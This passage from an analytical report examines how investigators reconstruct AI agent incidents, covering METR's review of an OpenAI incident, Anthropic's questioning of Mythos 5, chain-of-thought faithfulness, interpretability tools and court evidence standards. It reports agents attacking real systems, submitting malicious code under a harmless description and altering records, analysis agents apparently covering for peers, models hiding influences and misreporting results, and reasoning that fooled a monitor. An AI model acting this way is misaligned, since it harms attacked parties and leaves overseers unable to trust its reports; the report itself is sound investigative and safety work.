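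The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the evidence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two data sets. They could also be too lenient about the conduct they were reviewing. When an agent in the incident submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

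Wijk and colleagues found no case in which their AI analysts lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also argue that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Both points are fair. Having another company's model reread a random sample of the transcripts would take little extra work and improve the check, since that model would be less likely to miss the same things as Sol.

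### How independent was it?

Critics objected to almost every term of the arrangement. They thought the team was too small and the questions were too narrow. They also said that an analysis by one of the models involved would fail if the models were covering for one another, which is the case that matters most. Some argued that nobody should call the result independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR back. They wanted a body more like the National Transportation Safety Board, with editorial control over its reports and a law requiring companies to submit to its investigations.

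OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases the others. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which a reader would need to know to begin answering the question about training.

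METR defends the exercise as an excellent precedent. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied unredacted transcripts, answered questions while its own investigation was unfinished, and twice invited the team back to fill gaps the team had identified. Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict that critics had suspected. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

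The critics are right about the causal questions, because the terms made those almost impossible to answer. But they go too far if they dismiss the rest of the report. It shows that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the activity, that agents had altered records, and that the report's own analysis had serious weaknesses. A company with full control of the text would have had little reason to publish these findings.

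Other agreements give evaluators more freedom. For its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. Anthropic's September agreement for an investigation of its own incidents initially allowed eight weeks, compared with the two days that OpenAI first planned. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR and three other groups that let it redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

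All of these are contracts that a company chose to sign. The transportation board, by contrast, can issue subpoenas. It also relies on engineers from the companies it investigates, because they know the equipment best, but it writes the findings itself. That combination would suit AI incidents, where the developer's staff may be the only people who know how a data set was assembled.

### What fuller records would cost

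Privacy is the strongest reason to keep fewer records. A log complete enough to replay an agent's actions contains everything the agent read, which may include medical files or a family's emails. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from such data. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers contracts under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A hospital may have good reasons to want such a contract, but if its agent harms a patient, investigators may have no log to replay.

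Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep complete logs for a short default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation, or from the start when an agent does riskier work, such as handling people's money. This works well for a deleted database, which somebody notices within a day, but badly for discrimination, which may take years to show up in the statistics. A bank could keep the inputs to each decision about a person for longer and delete everything else, since rerunning a credit score takes far less information than rerunning an agent.

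Trade secrets are a better reason to limit publication than to limit investigation. A competitor could learn enough from thousands of pages of a model's reasoning to perhaps improve its own model. An investigator who reads the same pages on the company's premises, under a duty of confidence, poses much less risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest such on-site access for serious incidents. Records of hacking incidents need similar arrangements for security, because they may contain stolen passwords and working methods of attack.

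Limited storage is a weak excuse for not keeping records, at least for high-risk tests. A transcript of ten million tokens takes up about 40 megabytes, so at that size all 1,300 from the OpenAI investigation would fit on a laptop. Copies of the agents' files and machines take more space, and a company with a billion users can't keep records of everything those users do. Reading the records can cost far more than storing them, as METR's $400,000 in computing shows.

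Companies also have a less respectable reason to keep few records, which is that a complete log may help somebody sue them. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage thorough documentation. Disclosure rules can make this worse, because a court can only order a company to hand over what it has. A duty to preserve the system's state after a serious incident would remove much of the advantage of keeping little. The duty could start when the company first learns of the incident, cover the model as well as the logs, and last until an investigator or a court ends it.

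## What interpretability and a model's own account can add

Besides replaying an incident, investigators who have a preserved model can study the reasoning it wrote, ask it why it acted, or examine the numbers it computed. Each of these three methods yields something that sounds like an explanation, but it answers a contrastive question only if it identifies a difference-maker. Suppose the shop's agent was processing the settings file, the engineer's request and the date when it deleted the live database. Investigators could not tell from an accurate list of those three things which one to change to prevent another deletion.

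### Does the written reasoning contain the cause?

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this causally, requiring the prompt to influence the answer through the written reasoning. The reasoning must be sufficient, meaning it determines the answer, and necessary, meaning the model did not get the answer directly from the prompt. A model that settles on an answer and then writes plausible reasons for it can meet the first condition but not the second.

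Researchers usually measure faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The first two steps are a small replay experiment showing that the hint made the difference. This gives the researchers a known answer to compare with the reasoning.

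In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when reasoning models used a hint in the prompt, they often mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result and tests reasoning differently, by inserting an error into it and checking whether the rest of the output follows the error. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. How much the steps matter depends on how difficult the task is.

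A model's reasoning can also omit some kinds of influence far more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone who read that model's reasoning after an incident would usually see the influence of a harmful hint but almost never that of a helpful one.

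Many products show users only the final answer, which may leave out still more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them, with rates from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. But the study counted every answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, and in a few cases the model would probably have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

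### Questioning Mythos 5

Anthropic questioned the models for its September assessment by cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human, and sampling the model's reply.

Separate copies of Mythos 5, which didn't have the earlier context, judged 79% of the tool outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning made that judgement in about 1% of actions, treated the output as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in 27%. The comparison shows that the earlier context changed the model's judgement, but it doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model's own plan and earlier conclusions. It also explains only the judgement, which may not be why the model attacked.

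When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm, the answer depended on when and how it asked:

- Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the malicious package.
- Around action 1,690, the software replaced the long history with a summary to save space, and the figure jumped to about 40%.
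- The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, and in 27% when the question came with a promise that its operators would not read the reply.

Anthropic thinks the last result suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with humans. That may be right, but a promise of privacy also implies that there is something to confess. Either way, an investigator who asked only once could have got almost any answer.

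When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit what it was doing. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of what the model believed. Investigators still can't tell from them whether a model that admitted the danger would have stopped.

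Questioning worked better with Claude Opus 4.7. It said that it was dealing with a real company 89% of the time, and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. Permission was the right difference-maker to mention, since the model's behaviour in the replays depended on it. But when Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's live system, it answered every time that nobody had. Investigators therefore need a replay to tell whether an answer is a useful hypothesis or a confession that a leading question can produce.

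### Why this word rather than that one

Interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a model so that they don't have to rely on its own account. A model processes text one fragment at a time, through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each fragment. The model uses the last activation to score every possible next fragment, and the difference between two scores determines how much more probable one fragment is than the other.

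*Contrastive attribution* divides that difference among parts of the prompt or of the model. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) uses the prompt "Rome is in" and asks which components lead a model to favour "Italy" over "France". In the shop, we can take the moment when the agent is about to write the name of the database to delete, with invented scores:

| Part of the prompt | Adds to the score for "live" | Adds to the score for "test" | Difference |
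|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request to clean up | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The heading in the settings file | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A comment mentioning customers' orders | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A difference of 2 makes "live" about 7.4 times as probable as "test" (e², where e is about 2.718). The engineer's request adds equally to both scores, so it cancels out, as Lewis and Lipton thought a shared cause should. The heading accounts for the agent's preference. Without it, the difference would be −1, and "test" would be about 2.7 times as probable as "live".

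That last step assumes that the other contributions would stay the same, but in a real model they often change. *Activation Scaling* therefore takes as an axiom that a component is influential only if intervening on it meaningfully alters the behaviour.

The researcher also has to choose the foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) searches the model's ten most probable words at the point of failure for one that would plausibly have led to a more correct continuation. If there is none, it searches a stronger model's ten most probable words, and if that fails too, a person chooses. This works when the foil is a single word, such as the name of the other database. A foil such as "it asked first" is harder, because an agent can ask in hundreds of ways and may have decided against it many pages earlier.

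### Tracing a circuit

*Circuit tracing* follows the influences through the model's layers. Researchers first break activations into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents each activation as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then labels each pattern by examining the texts in which it is most active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. Researchers then work backwards from a chosen word and estimate how much each feature contributed to it, producing an *attribution graph*. Anthropic introduced its version in 2025 and summarised it for general readers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

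*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 that closely resembles an incident. Testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The contrastive question is why it gave its own number rather than the tool's.

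The attribution graph contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model was still reading the problem, so the model had apparently worked out the sum before it used the calculator. When it wrote its answer, it drew on both this early result and the calculator's output, but more strongly on the early result.

This is a contrastive explanation with a specific foil, and it comes much closer to identifying a cause than a list of active concepts would. But the strengths in such a graph are estimates. A simple check would be to give the model sums too long for it to do without the calculator. If it then reported the calculator's wrong results, the early answer very likely made the difference.

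### Putting an activation into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own invention, the *natural language autoencoder*, produces English descriptions of activations. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

1. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
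3. Training rewards the first for descriptions that let the second get close to the original, and makes the second better at rebuilding.

A score of 0 means the second model does no better than guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' versions reach 0.6 to 0.8. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and some are plainly false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description cited a specific source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several fragments are also more reliable.

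Researchers can also intervene on a model by editing a description of its activation. In one test, the prompt asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in it indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This does identify a difference-maker, because changing something inside the model changed its behaviour. The technique is still unreliable. A similar edit meant to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

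Without such an intervention, a description may reveal little about causes. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with the correct option marked and then one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, and asked a judge to determine from the autoencoder's description alone whether the mark had caused the error. Their improved autoencoders produced fewer false claims and did better on most other tests, but no better on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case a better autoencoder won't help.

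The *template lens* is simpler. Researchers collect many passages in which a certain word, such as "perhaps", comes next, and average the activations just before it. They then measure how closely an activation from the incident resembles that average. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public release that includes a template lens for the open model Qwen3.6-27B, describes all of its lenses as reading out the words an activation is poised to become. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside reviewer invited by Anthropic judged one of the related lenses "useful (but limited)" for investigating unusual behaviour, mainly for generating hypotheses.

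### Did Mythos 5 have unspoken doubts?

Anthropic used both tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning described its environment as simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The template lens detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

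Anthropic calls this evidence only "weakly suggestive", because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the lens gives scores for single words, which are hard to interpret. Some of the results also have an innocent reading. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it was likely to continue, so the phrase may only summarise the text.

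The 19% figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not report how often the descriptions call things real when a model is in a genuine simulation and says so. One of the published examples refers to a "real" checkout page having loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. If the signal appears in 15% of such actions, finding it in 19% is very weak evidence that something was different about the incident, but it would be strong evidence if the rate were 2%.

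Even proof that Mythos 5 had hidden doubts would not explain why it went ahead, because in the replays, evidence that increased its doubt did not make it more careful. Doubt matters more in deciding whether the model made a mistake or knowingly took a risk.

### Testing the tools against known answers

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's behaviour, so they struggle to mark an explanation right or wrong. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore tested whether interpretability tools help someone predict the result of an experiment. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), first runs the experiments:

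1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

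In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function for random numbers. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept true claims only if the rate had changed by at least 50 points, and false claims only if it had changed by at most 15. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

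Another AI agent then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The scores below are the chance that the agent rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

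| Agent making the predictions | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No agent with a tool beat the same agent with only the transcript, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, for a reasoning model, and after an automated overnight search for better ways to use the tools.

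The agents took the tools seriously and sometimes benefited, but the descriptions usually mentioned the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. In one failure, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. With only the transcript, the agent had noticed where the name came from, but the descriptions were full of famous streamers, so it wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

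This is strong evidence that reading activations with these tools adds little to a careful reading of the transcript for judging whether editing a short prompt would change a common behaviour. It is also evidence against interest, because it comes from Anthropic's researchers and fellows, and Anthropic uses such tools in its safety assessments.

The result applies less directly to incidents. The conversations were at most 8,000 characters, whereas Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. The behaviours had to occur in at least 30% of responses, which excludes most rare and dangerous ones. Many were simple coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agents from changing anything inside the model, because that would come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. CHIVE therefore did not test interventions like the one with odd and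 even numbers. Karvonen and colleagues conclude in a blog post on the findings that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools do better.

The same experiments can test whether models can predict their own behavior. In one test, a user described a quarrel and gave an opinion about who was at fault, and the model agreed. The model was then asked whether it would have judged differently without the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B answered yes every time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered no every time, regardless of which answer was correct. After training on CHIVE's results, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82% of the cases where yes was correct and 9% of the cases where it was wrong. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used the same pipeline to produce data from a newer model.

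Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so training did not appear to give them any special access to their own workings. The question is still open, because an earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test. For now, investigators have little reason to trust a model's account of its own behaviour more than another capable model's reading of the same transcript.

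### Is it worth looking inside?

One argument for internal evidence is that written reasoning can mislead the people and programs that rely on it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Written reasoning may also disappear, because future models might do more of their thinking in activations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that this would hurt investigations even if a model could still correctly answer every yes-or-no question about itself, because investigators need the written reasoning to work out what to ask. Without it, they would need another source of hypotheses.

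Natural language autoencoders have already helped researchers trace a model's behaviour to its cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's native language was not English. This led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Replays with edited prompts could not have found that data, but a clever guess might have. When Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to Opus 4.5, it named the right cause among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and the older Opus 4.1 did so in all 10.

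People who favour edited replays can argue that most investigators want to know what would have prevented the behaviour, and a replay measures that directly. A full CHIVE investigation costs only about two dollars in fees for the AI investigator, and a judge or an engineer can understand the result without learning what an activation is. Internal tools also require access to the model, because investigators have to run it on the transcript to obtain its activations. METR could not have used them on the research model that OpenAI had locked away. Unlike a replay, though, internal tools don't require anyone to rebuild the files and websites the agent was using.

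The replay side has the better case for questions about instructions, warnings and permissions, which cover much of what developers and courts need. Its case is weaker when the suspected cause is a belief that no edit to the text can change without changing other things too. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and didn't. Its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it suspected one. Making the scenario more realistic might reduce the suspicion, but would also change other things the model responds to. A more precise experiment would weaken the suspicion by editing the model's activations, leave the text unchanged, and count how often the model resorted to blackmail. This is still a replay, and it is probably the most useful thing interpretability can offer an investigator.

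### What a court should ask for

American federal judges already have a test for unfamiliar science. In 1993, at an earlier stage of the *Daubert* case over the morning-sickness drug, the Supreme Court told them to consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the expert more likely than not used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. In August 2025, a rules committee of the federal courts published a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

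Suppose a claimant's expert testifies that a natural language autoencoder shows an agent *knew* it was attacking a real company. The defendant could object that in CHIVE, the same kind of tool did not improve predictions when researchers could check the answers. The claimant could reply that CHIVE tested predictions about behaviour, while her expert is describing a belief. That reply is fair, but it means the expert has not explained why the agent attacked and still needs separate evidence that the method detects beliefs.

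Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have started to collect such evidence. Their descriptions mentioned being in a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. A court should ask for a similar check on material much closer to the case. The expert could run the tool on transcripts from the same model, some from real systems and some from simulations, without knowing which was which. The share of simulations that the expert wrongly called real would be the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*. The expert should also do better than a second expert who had only the transcripts, since otherwise the tool adds nothing.

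A lawyer could also cherry-pick a damning description from almost any long transcript, because each one yields thousands of descriptions. To guard against this when it searched for rationalisation, Anthropic counted an answer only if the signal appeared in at least ten fragments and in at least three of five repeated descriptions. Courts could require experts to set such a rule before they see the output, and to disclose all of the output.

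The other side also needs to be able to repeat the work. Researchers have published autoencoders for some open models, but Anthropic's tools for its own models depend on activations that outsiders can't normally obtain. A developer that used such tools to clear its model should have to let an opposing expert run them too. The same rule should apply to replays, whose results can depend on invented tool outputs and an AI grader's judgement. With replays, though, the opposing expert can propose a different edit and see what the model does.
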